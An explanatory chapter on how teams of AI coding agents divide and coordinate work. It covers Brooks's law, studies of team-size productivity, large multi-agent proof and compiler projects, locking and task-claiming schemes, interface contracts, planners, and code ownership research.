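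## Adding more agents

Most of the experiments so far involved two agents, but a developer can just as easily start ten or a hundred. The best-known argument against doing so is about people. Fred Brooks had managed the development of an IBM operating system, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." This is now called Brooks's law. He gave three reasons:

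- *Learning*: newcomers have to learn the project, and people who already know it have to stop working to teach them.
- *Communication*: *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need to talk.
- *Indivisible work*: some steps have to wait for others, so more people can't speed them up. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

A small calculation shows how communication and indivisible work limit a team. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be shared. If *n* agents split the other 90 hours equally and each spends six minutes with every other agent, the job takes

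10 + 90/*n* + 0.1(*n* − 1) hours

| Agents | Hours if every pair talks for six minutes | Hours if nobody needs to talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 19 |
| 30 | 15.9 | 13 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 10.1 |

If every pair of agents communicates, 30 agents finish fastest, 100 are slower than 10, and 1,000 are slower than one. Extra agents never slow the work if none of them need to communicate, but they soon stop helping because 10 hours of the work can't be divided among them.

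Agents learn a codebase differently from people. An agent can read a file in seconds without interrupting a colleague, and a developer can copy a running agent with its whole conversation. But an agent started from scratch knows only its instructions and what it reads about the project, so each new one has to read the relevant code again. Anthropic notes in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, whereas people may hold long meetings to agree on a direction before they build anything.

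Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started building a game at the same time, 18 created a Git branch called `mvp-game-loop`. A team of similar agents may duplicate a lot of work unless something differentiates them.

Brooks's law is about people who join a project late. The experiments below set the number of agents at the start, so they test Brooks's points about communication and indivisible work, but not the law itself.

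### Do larger human teams produce less?

Researchers disagree about whether programmers produce less per person in larger teams. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than team size in open-source projects, but Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that output per person fell as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) compares the two studies, which used very different methods.

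| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58, each with more than 50 contributors |
| Team size | People who committed code in a 5-day window | People who committed code in the past 295 days |
| Output | Commits in the same 5 days | Commits, and size of edits, in 7 days |
| Commits when the team doubles | About 2.5 times as many | About 1.2 times as many |

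The last row follows from the fitted exponents. Sornette and colleagues found that commits scale roughly with the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplies commits by about 2.5 (2^(4/3)). Scholtes and colleagues found that commits per team member scale with team size to the power −0.75. Total commits therefore scale with team size to the power 0.25, and doubling the team multiplies them by about 1.2 (2^0.25).

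Each group's way of counting probably pushes its result in the direction it found. Just before a release, more people are active and each may commit more often, so a short window can show rising output per person even if nobody makes anyone else more productive. With a 295-day window, someone who fixed one typo months ago still counts as a team member and lowers the average. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Scholtes and colleagues got a similar result when they left out everyone who had committed only once.

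Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other group's projects. Output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects when measured with Sornette's method, and more slowly in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set when measured with Scholtes's. So the choice of projects explains little of the disagreement. They also found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had discarded statistically weak results, which removed many of the small exponents. Scholtes's group had included the first months of each project, when a few people often upload a lot of code written earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. Correcting both biases and using all the projects roughly halved the disagreement.

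The two sides disagree less about large teams. Sornette and colleagues found that the advantage disappears above 30 to 50 active contributors. Gut and Goldman also cite a study by Gote and colleagues in which growth slightly helped teams of fewer than 20 and hurt larger ones.

In open-source projects, a few people write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Sornette and colleagues show that this alone could make output grow faster than team size. But this possible cause of faster growth would hardly apply to agents that are copies of one model, because they are all about equally productive.

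The explanation for falling productivity carries over better to agents. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks* (the 2019 paper on the tool git2net), Scholtes and colleagues linked the loss to co-editing, with productivity falling most in projects where each developer had to build on more people's changes as the team grew. If the same is true of agents, the number of agents matters less than how many others each one depends on.

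### From two agents to four

Khatua and colleagues ran a small trial with more than two agents on 46 tasks from three of CooperBench's task sets. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The researchers present this as evidence that adding agents makes coordination harder.

But the larger teams probably had more work to do as well. Khatua and colleagues don't say how many features these teams had to build, but each agent in CooperBench normally gets one, so four agents would have had four features instead of two. A single agent would also fail more often with four features than with two, and the trial didn't test a single agent on the larger job for comparison.

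Two simple models help separate these effects. In one, each agent fails independently, so the success rate with *n* agents is *s*^*n*, where *s* is the success rate of a single agent. The two-agent result gives *s* = √0.686, or about 0.83. In the other, each pair of agents fails independently, so the success rate is 0.686^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

| Agents | Pairs | Result | Model with failures per agent | Model with failures per pair |
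|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

The results lie between the two models, as they would if both kinds of failure occurred. For example, a 12% chance of failure per agent and 11% per pair would give success rates of about 69%, 48% and 30%. A close fit isn't surprising with two adjustable numbers and only three results. If each percentage comes from about 46 tasks, it could also easily be off by 13 points in either direction, including the two-agent figure on which both models are based. The trial is therefore compatible with Brooks's point about pairs but doesn't confirm it.

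Anthropic tested larger teams, of 10 to 80 agents, on a less well-defined job. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a repository. As the teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but closed few of them, apparently because the requests often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

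Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Instructions that assigned roles or named one agent chief executive made little difference. The games were bad in every case, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players, so a team can apparently have a high merge rate without building something coherent.

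### A thousand agents on one proof

The strongest evidence that large teams can work comes from mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. *Formalising* a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. The result is a large body of code, so agents can work on it together much as they would on a program.

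Anthropic has done this twice. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the two runs:

| | Published in September 2026 | Published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Human direction during the run | One researcher | None |
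| Shared tools | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | Git and a general-purpose database |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the extra agents don't explain all of the speedup, because the run also used a newer model and Anthropic supplied 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the earlier run. The speedup was also smaller than the increase in team size. If the earlier team had 50 agents working throughout, it used 13,200 agent-hours, compared with 28,700 in the later run.

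Still, a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so the run could never have finished in 28.7 hours if most pairs had needed to talk. If the one lead had spent the whole run talking to its 999 helpers in turn, each would have got only 1 minute and 43 seconds. Instead, the agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

They could work this way because of how formal proofs fit together. Suppose theorem C follows from theorems A and B. Once all three theorems are stated, one agent can prove C assuming A and B, while two others prove A and B. The agent working on C doesn't need to know how the others prove their theorems, because any correct proofs of A and B will do.

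Ordinary code rarely divides so cleanly. In the earlier price cache example, the functions' names and arguments didn't show that code changing a price also had to delete the cached copy. A Lean statement contains everything another proof can rely on, so hidden rules like this can't cause trouble.

For the later run, Anthropic fixed 60 statements in advance: the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. It also provided the definitions those statements used and a one-sentence sketch of the route. This settled the most important interfaces before any agent started, but the agents still had to break the milestones into smaller steps.

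In the earlier run, the agents divided much more of the work themselves. The finished version has 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's report on the run. Prove2Me linked each statement to the smaller ones an agent had split it into, so other agents could find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. It also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which Anthropic says made checking faster. Each proof had its own file, so many agents could work without editing the same one.

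Lean handled much of the quality control by rejecting any proof that contained a mistake, so no other agent had to read the proof to catch it. Most programs have no equivalent check. A test suite tries only some inputs, so a faulty patch can pass and cause problems later in another agent's work.

Even so, early attempts at the formalisation failed without Prove2Me, as DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, also reports. According to Martin, the agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Large teams can also run into hardware limits. When all the agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

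### Which tasks benefit from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *independent* teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. *Centralised* teams had an orchestrator, *decentralised* teams discussed the task, and *hybrid* teams had both an orchestrator and discussion. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

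| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

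Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read news about a company while another searches its filings and a third looks at its operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a sequence of short steps: looking up the recipe, moving the ingredients, and crafting the item. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although a single agent could look up the recipe instantly and every agent could already see the inventory. These results fit Brooks's point about indivisible work.

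The small losses on SWE-bench Verified are weaker evidence about shared codebases than they seem. Each task is one bug, so there is often little work to divide, and nobody asked the agents to combine several separate changes. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, and a loss of 2% or even 15% could be chance.

The design also puts teams at a disadvantage they wouldn't always have in practice. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member of a larger team could do less. This is the right comparison for someone with a fixed amount to spend, but a company in a hurry might pay for ten agents with a full budget each.

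Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That makes some sense, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. But the statistical effect behind the rule was no longer firmly established once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. They tested at most nine agents, and the best number depended on the model and the kind of team. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did best with seven.

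Anthropic's August study gives another example of work that divides well, because an agent that misses a security flaw doesn't break another agent's work. A group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws, with a forum to coordinate on and instructions to review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the sections the separate agents had searched. Within those sections, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so communication made little difference to the agents' efficiency there.

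### What a team costs

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, even if it finishes sooner. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts the usual figure at 3 to 10 times as many for an equivalent task. Each agent has to load its own copy of the relevant context, exchange messages with other agents, and summarise its results when it hands work over. The added computation often makes the whole job take longer.

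The division of work among agents affects how many tokens they use. In one of Anthropic's experiments, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed the code, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore recommends giving a feature and its tests to the same agent, which already has the context behind the code.

Kim and colleagues measured the cost in *turns*, each of which is one round of reasoning and response:

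| Arrangement | Average turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Agents that could communicate did better than isolated ones, but on average they only matched the single agent, and they took about four to six times as many turns. The researchers fitted a formula in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, close to the square that Brooks's pairs would suggest. However, the exponent reflects how the teams were organised as well as how many agents they had, because the formula was fitted to averages for different kinds of team. Teams of three took anywhere from 11 to 26 turns depending on their structure.

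Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied only the number of agents. Teams of 1 to 32 built eight kinds of web application, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens *per agent* were lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the most efficient size. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. The per-agent figure can fall even as the total rises, because the total is divided among more agents.

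Wu and colleagues also tried Brooks's remedy, the *surgical team*, in which a few specialists make most of the changes and everyone else supports them. In their version, a coordinator assigned the work to specialised agents and limited which of them could talk to each other. This setup matched existing multi-agent systems on quality and used about as many tokens, but was slower.

High costs can still be acceptable if the result is valuable enough. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. Without a single-agent attempt at the same job for comparison, we can't tell how much of that money went on coordination.

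## Dividing the work: locks, planners and shared task lists

Agents working on unrelated code don't need to exchange messages about it, so dividing the work well can save a lot of communication. David Parnas made this argument for human programmers in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He advised listing the design decisions that are likely to change and hiding each one inside a single *module*, a part of the program that other parts use only through its interface. His example was a program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. Giving each processing step its own module makes every module depend on how the lines are stored, so changing the storage format means changing all of them. Parnas proposed hiding the format in one module and having the others get characters through its interface, so that only that module has to change.

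This predicts that two agents can work in different modules without coordinating, as long as the interface between the modules stays the same and describes everything the other side needs to know. The earlier price cache example fails the second condition because the functions' names and arguments didn't show the rule about deleting cached copies.

Designers of later tools assumed that programmers' work would sometimes overlap anyway. One, Palantír, warns a programmer who starts editing code that depends on something a colleague is changing. But somebody still has to resolve the conflict, and *Cassandra* (Kasi and Sarma, 2013) reports that people who used such warnings took consistently longer than a control group without them.

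Their own tool, Cassandra, tries to avoid conflicts by changing the order of tasks:

1. Developers list the files they expect to edit for each task, and the tool finds other files connected to these by function calls.
2. It marks two tasks as conflicting if both would edit the same file, or if one would edit a file connected to the other's.
3. A solver looks for an order in which conflicting tasks never run at the same time.
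4. If no such order exists, the solver ignores some of the conflicts and tries again.

For example, if Alice is changing the arguments of a function that computes areas, Cassandra gives Bob an unrelated plotting task before the task that calls that function.

In the histories of four open-source projects, Cassandra's task orderings would have avoided most conflicts, including 36 of 40 in Storm. However, Kasi and Sarma gave the solver the conflicts that had occurred, which nobody knows in advance. They also didn't merge the changes in the new order, because reordering them created different conflicts. In the five simulated cases where no ordering could avoid every conflict, Cassandra avoided only 35% or 47% of 522 conflicts, depending on which conflicts it ignored first.

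### Locks

With file locks, an agent has to obtain a file's lock before editing the file. The harness gives the lock to one agent at a time, and the others wait until that agent releases it. This stops agents from overwriting each other's edits, but it can cause a *deadlock*. If agent A has locked `prices.py` and is waiting for `invoice.py`, while agent B has locked `invoice.py` and is waiting for `prices.py`, neither can continue until one gives up its lock.

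Databases routinely use locks, but a database operation usually takes milliseconds, while an agent may hold a lock for minutes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten pairs of office and server-administration tasks designed to conflict. Agents needed locks for reading as well as writing, and kept them until they finished. Because agents read widely before changing anything, they deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. Two agents working in parallel finished only 4% faster than two working in turn, so the locks removed nearly all the benefit of parallel work. These weren't coding tasks, but coding agents also read many files before they edit.

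Locking only the files that agents edit would reduce the waiting, but it wouldn't prevent semantic conflicts. If A adds the price cache in one file and B writes the bulk update in another, they never compete for a lock.

### Editing first and checking afterwards

Another approach, *optimistic concurrency control*, lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts when they try to save their changes. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a version for coding agents called STORM:

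1. Each file has a version number, and the harness records the version of every file an agent reads.
2. When the agent submits an edit, the harness checks whether any of those files has changed since the agent read it.
3. If none has, the harness saves the edit and increases the edited file's version number.
4. If one has, the harness rejects the edit and tells the agent what changed.

This could catch the cache conflict that a Git merge misses. If B read the file with the update function before A added the cache, the harness would reject B's bulk update, and B could read the new code before trying again. Rejected edits waste work, however, and two agents may keep invalidating each other's edits. To prevent that, STORM briefly reserves the file for an agent whose edit it has rejected.

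Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries from which the benchmark's designers had removed the code inside the functions. A manager split the missing code among up to four agents. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Team with separate worktrees | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
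| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM did better than separate worktrees with every model, but better than a single agent only with Sonnet. Pooling the tests, which gives large libraries more weight, put STORM ahead of the single agent with all three models. But the teams also had more steps. The single agent had 100, while each team member had 80 per task and the manager another 50. The comparison with worktrees is therefore better evidence for STORM than the comparison with a single agent.

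Lyu and colleagues got much worse results from a stricter optimistic method that made an agent restart its whole task after any conflict. Agents restarted 0.95 times per run, took longer than agents working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. STORM rejects only the latest edit and leaves the agent's conversation intact, which probably explains part of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

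Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. The system was 1.4 times as fast as having agents work in turn and used about 15% more tokens. In 5 of 100 runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered.

Locks may still be the better choice when agents are expensive to run, because an agent that can't get a lock needn't start. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends them for this reason, but its own implementation didn't avoid the unnecessary runs. In one of its tests with GPT-4o, the model still ran in every session before the system discarded the reviewer's edit.

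### Claiming tasks on a shared list

Two agents can also fix the same bug in different files, which file locks won't prevent. With a shared task list, an agent picks an unclaimed task, marks it as claimed, does the work and marks it as finished.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated this with up to 32 agents. These were simple programs choosing from a pool of abstract tasks, with no language model and no real code. Some had no coordination. Others had to lock a task before working on it, and a third group also skipped tasks that the shared record listed as finished. With 32 agents, the results were:

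| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone allowed a lot of repeated work because an agent could lock a task that another agent had already finished and released. In a separate simulation with more competition for tasks, agents with locks repeated 180 tasks, while agents with no coordination repeated 36. The drop to 0% isn't surprising, since Sarkar programmed the agents to skip every finished task. The simulation shows why a list needs to record finished work as well as current claims, but it doesn't measure how much real agents would benefit.

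In practice, agents may not check a shared list at the right time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared a log and notes while improving libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Agent B checked the log only at the start of its session and submitted the same improvement as Agent A two minutes after A did. B then posted a note claiming its next direction, but A did not check the notes after that and did the same work.

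A harness can prevent this by making agents check and claim a task in one step. Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, and each claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one of the files and the other agent had to choose a different task. A claim can outlast its agent, for example if the agent crashes, so Sarkar's locks expire unless the agent renews them.

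Agents at the consultancy Thoughtworks developed a shared list by accident. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers and their agents spent four days building a system for handling airline disruptions. The engineers had told the agents to store their plans in the repository and push every commit, mainly to catch build failures early. This also let the agents see each other's plans and progress.

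One agent was writing a component that checks whether a recovery plan breaks any rules, while another was writing code that needed this component to search for good plans. Both had noted in their work plans where the two parts would connect. When one agent marked a step as in progress, the other left it alone, and could read notes on how the code worked once the step was finished. Edwards-Alexander recognised this as a *blackboard*, a shared memory that independent programs use to build on each other's partial results. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system described in 1980, worked this way.

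The frequent pushes overloaded the servers that ran the tests, so the engineers told the agents to push only larger, coherent changes. That fixed the overload, but the agents no longer got continuous updates. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping such a board outside version control, as the thousand-agent Fermat run did with its database. He doubts that he could reliably get agents to coordinate this way again, and he reports no measurements of how much it helped.

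### Fixing interfaces before the work starts

A task list can show that agent B needs something from agent A, but not what A's code will look like. If the agents agree on the interface first, B can write code that uses it while A is still working. This prevents mismatched names and return values. But if the interface turns out to be wrong, every agent that relies on it may have to change its code.

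Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, built a harness that handles such agreements. An agent declares the names, arguments and results of the functions it will write. The harness creates *stubs*, empty functions with those names, so that other agents can refer to them before the code is finished. When the agent submits its code, the harness compares it with the declaration and rejects the code if it can prove a mismatch. If the agent changes the declaration, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

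Agents often didn't keep to the interfaces they declared. When Claude Opus 4.6 agents built 104 Python libraries, the harness found code that didn't match its declared interface in 54% of the tasks. In 62%, an agent revised an interface that others already depended on. These figures suggest that agreeing on an interface once isn't enough, but they don't mean that the finished programs would have failed, since agents might have found some of the problems themselves.

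Xue and colleagues compared four arrangements with five models on three benchmarks. Teams using AECP passed about 52% of the tests on average, compared with 48% for teams whose manager merged separate worktrees, 47% for a single agent, and 41% for teams that sent free-form messages. AECP used 46% more tokens than the single agent. With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP made little difference on at least two of the benchmarks, scoring one point lower than the single agent on one and three points higher on the other.

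These gains may not all come from the declared interfaces, because AECP also passes on what one agent has learned about a piece of code when another agent opens it. Xue and colleagues didn't report how much each feature contributed to the test scores. The harness checks the code without running it, so it can find a missing argument but not a broken rule about deleting cached prices.

### Warning agents or scheduling around the conflict

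*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduces NP-Bench, which compares Palantír-style warnings with Cassandra-style schedules. Muku's planner starts with a list of the files and interfaces that each task will edit or use, respectively. It puts tasks that edit the same file into different batches and merges each interface change before any code that relies on it.

Suppose Agent A changes what a function in `prices.py` returns, and Agents B and C both have to edit `invoice.py`, which calls that function. A and B can work at the same time, but A's patch merges first and B receives a description of the new return value. C waits for the next batch because it has to edit the same file as B.

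Muku tested this with simulations and live tests. In the simulations, scripted agents made prepared edits, which the benchmark merged with Git. In the live tests, real coding agents wrote the code. One changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another wrote code that added up invoices. The table shows how often the merged program worked.

| Test | Kind of agent | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
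|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine different scenarios | Scripted | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Changed invoice field | Live, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Changed invoice field | Live, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Changed invoice field | Live, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The results follow largely from the rules of the simulation. A scripted agent switched to a compatible edit if it received a plan or a warning in time, and otherwise made a conflicting edit. Warnings prevented conflicts when tasks ran one after another, but arrived too late when tasks ran at the same time.

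The live results are better evidence, but they don't show that scheduling is better than warning. Agents that got the warning learned only that a teammate might be editing something, while agents that got the plan learned the exact new field and were told to use it. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of information. Other experiments suggest that the information mattered a great deal. Having it prevented most failures in Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, notices that named what had changed and its new value also worked well, though they arrived mid-task.

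A schedule also depends on knowing which files each task will need. Muku entered these by hand, while Liu and colleagues' managers had to work them out themselves. The managers tried to give each agent separate files, but 22% of first-round tasks still overlapped with another agent's files in teams of up to four agents, and 35% did in teams of up to eight. Half of the tasks in the four-agent teams also showed signs of depending on other tasks, although 91% involved only one file.

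Agents may edit files outside their assignment. In five live runs of NP-Bench, no agent edited a file that its plan had told it to leave alone. But Liu and colleagues found that agents on their larger tasks often ignored such instructions and overwrote each other's work.

### Planners with workers, and a job that wouldn't divide

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried several of these methods in turn on very large projects, and Lin described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

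Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but agents began to choose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the project.

The third design gave agents separate roles. *Planners* explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each *worker* completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a *judge* decided whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that they pushed to the same branch with minimal conflicts, but gives no conflict rate.

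Cursor also tried having one agent integrate the other agents' work, but dropped it because it slowed them down and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. But in the CooperBench rerun, pairs whose lead integrated both patches did better than a single agent. The number of agents could explain the difference, since one agent can integrate two patches much more easily than the output of hundreds of workers.

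Cursor's account doesn't compare the three designs on the same project with the same models and budget, and Lin says the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models. Planners also add overhead that small jobs may not justify. When Xue and colleagues let a lead agent choose the size of its team, it assigned only one worker to 39 of 104 tasks. The average time was 19% lower than with three workers on every task, and the average score was the same.

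Anthropic's C compiler project, which Carlini described in February 2026, had no planner. Its 16 agents claimed tasks with text files and usually took the next problem that seemed most obvious. They often had merge conflicts but could resolve them. Locks may have worked better here than at Cursor because each task had its own file, so an agent that found a task taken could choose another instead of waiting.

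A compiler is also unusually easy to divide. Its standard parts are well known, and existing test suites gave agents hundreds of separate failures to fix. The compiler expert Chris Lattner compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. Agents building something less familiar might need a planner to define the parts.

The division of work broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one huge job with one visible failure at a time, so there was only one task to claim, and claiming tasks didn't help. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

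Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that the agents could treat as correct. For each test, the harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, and compiling some of those with GCC as well narrowed it down. This let different agents find and fix different bugs.

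This was also an engineering account without a comparison group, but the change was unusually clear because the same agents went from repeating one another's work to fixing separate bugs. The method requires a trusted program that does the same job, which most new software doesn't have. Testing files separately also missed some faults. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler handled both, so Carlini had to add a search for those pairs.

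## Who answers for the whole program

A plan can assign every part of a program to an agent without assigning anyone to check the whole. When Cursor's agents had equal status, all of them avoided the difficult parts of the project. This may have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, though any of them would act on it if alone.

Programmers do this too. At Meta, they often ask a whole team to review a change, so no particular person has to do it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial with about 12,500 programmers. When a change was assigned only to a team, the review software also named one person, picked at random from its top three suggestions. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

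An agent may leave a fault alone for reasons other than diffusion of responsibility. In the earlier price cache example, the merged program still returns 100 after a bulk update changes the price to 80. Suppose a third agent, C, is writing the invoice page. If C never reads a price after a bulk update, it lacks information. If C sees the wrong price but has instructions to edit only the invoice page, it is following a narrow assignment. The cause is diffusion of responsibility only if C sees the wrong price, is free to fix it and would have fixed it if working alone, but leaves it to A or B.

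Researchers can tell these apart by running the same model alone and in a team, with the same information and permissions. If it leaves the price wrong in both cases, the team isn't the cause.

### Code that nobody owns

Researchers on code ownership study whether it matters that a particular person answers for a piece of code. In *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components had more faults, both before and after release, when they had more *minor contributors*, developers who had each made no more than 5% of the changes to the component. Faults were also more common where the top contributor had made a smaller share of the changes.

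*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) reports the same pattern in four Microsoft products. Files without a main contributor had on average six times as many bugs as other files. The researchers suggest this may be because nobody takes responsibility for maintaining and testing such a file, or because nobody knows it well. But ownership measures alone identified only about 38% of the files with bugs, so weak ownership can't explain every defect.

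The engineers Greiler and colleagues interviewed were concerned about files they were surprised to find many people editing. They didn't always worry about shared code, though. The Office team discourages strong ownership but makes sure that an expert on the area hears about each change and approves it.

The evidence from open-source projects is weaker. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) found a clear correlation between ownership and faults in fewer than half of seven Java projects, and module size mattered more. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) used better bug data from seven other projects and did find a relationship, but ownership added little to predictions based on a module's size, number of changes and number of developers. Large modules attract more contributors and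 have more room for bugs, which probably explains part of the correlation.

The structure of the organisation may matter as well. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili calculated eight measures for each of 3,404 program files in Windows Vista, including how many engineers had edited the file, how many of them had since left the company, and how far down the hierarchy one manager was in charge of at least 75% of the edits. Of the files that a model based on these measures predicted were likely to fail after release, 86% were failure-prone, and the model identified 84% of all failure-prone files. A model based on how much the code had changed scored 79% and 80%, and models based on complexity, test coverage or earlier bugs identified far fewer. The eight measures aren't purely organisational, since one is the number of edits.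 The data also come from a single product.

None of these studies included coding agents, and it isn't obvious how to count them. Suppose 100 agent sessions each make one commit to a component and then end. If each session counts as a contributor, the component has 100 minor contributors who have all left, and we would expect a lot of defects based on all three Microsoft studies. But if the sessions count as one contributor because they all run on the same model, the component has perfect ownership.

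Whether to count 100 copies of one model as one contributor or 100 depends on why ownership matters. If it matters because occasional contributors are less skilled, 100 copies are no worse than one. If it matters because occasional contributors don't know the code, each new session has the same problem, and the reasons for earlier decisions are lost unless an agent wrote them down. A session that has ended also can't follow up on a fault in its work.

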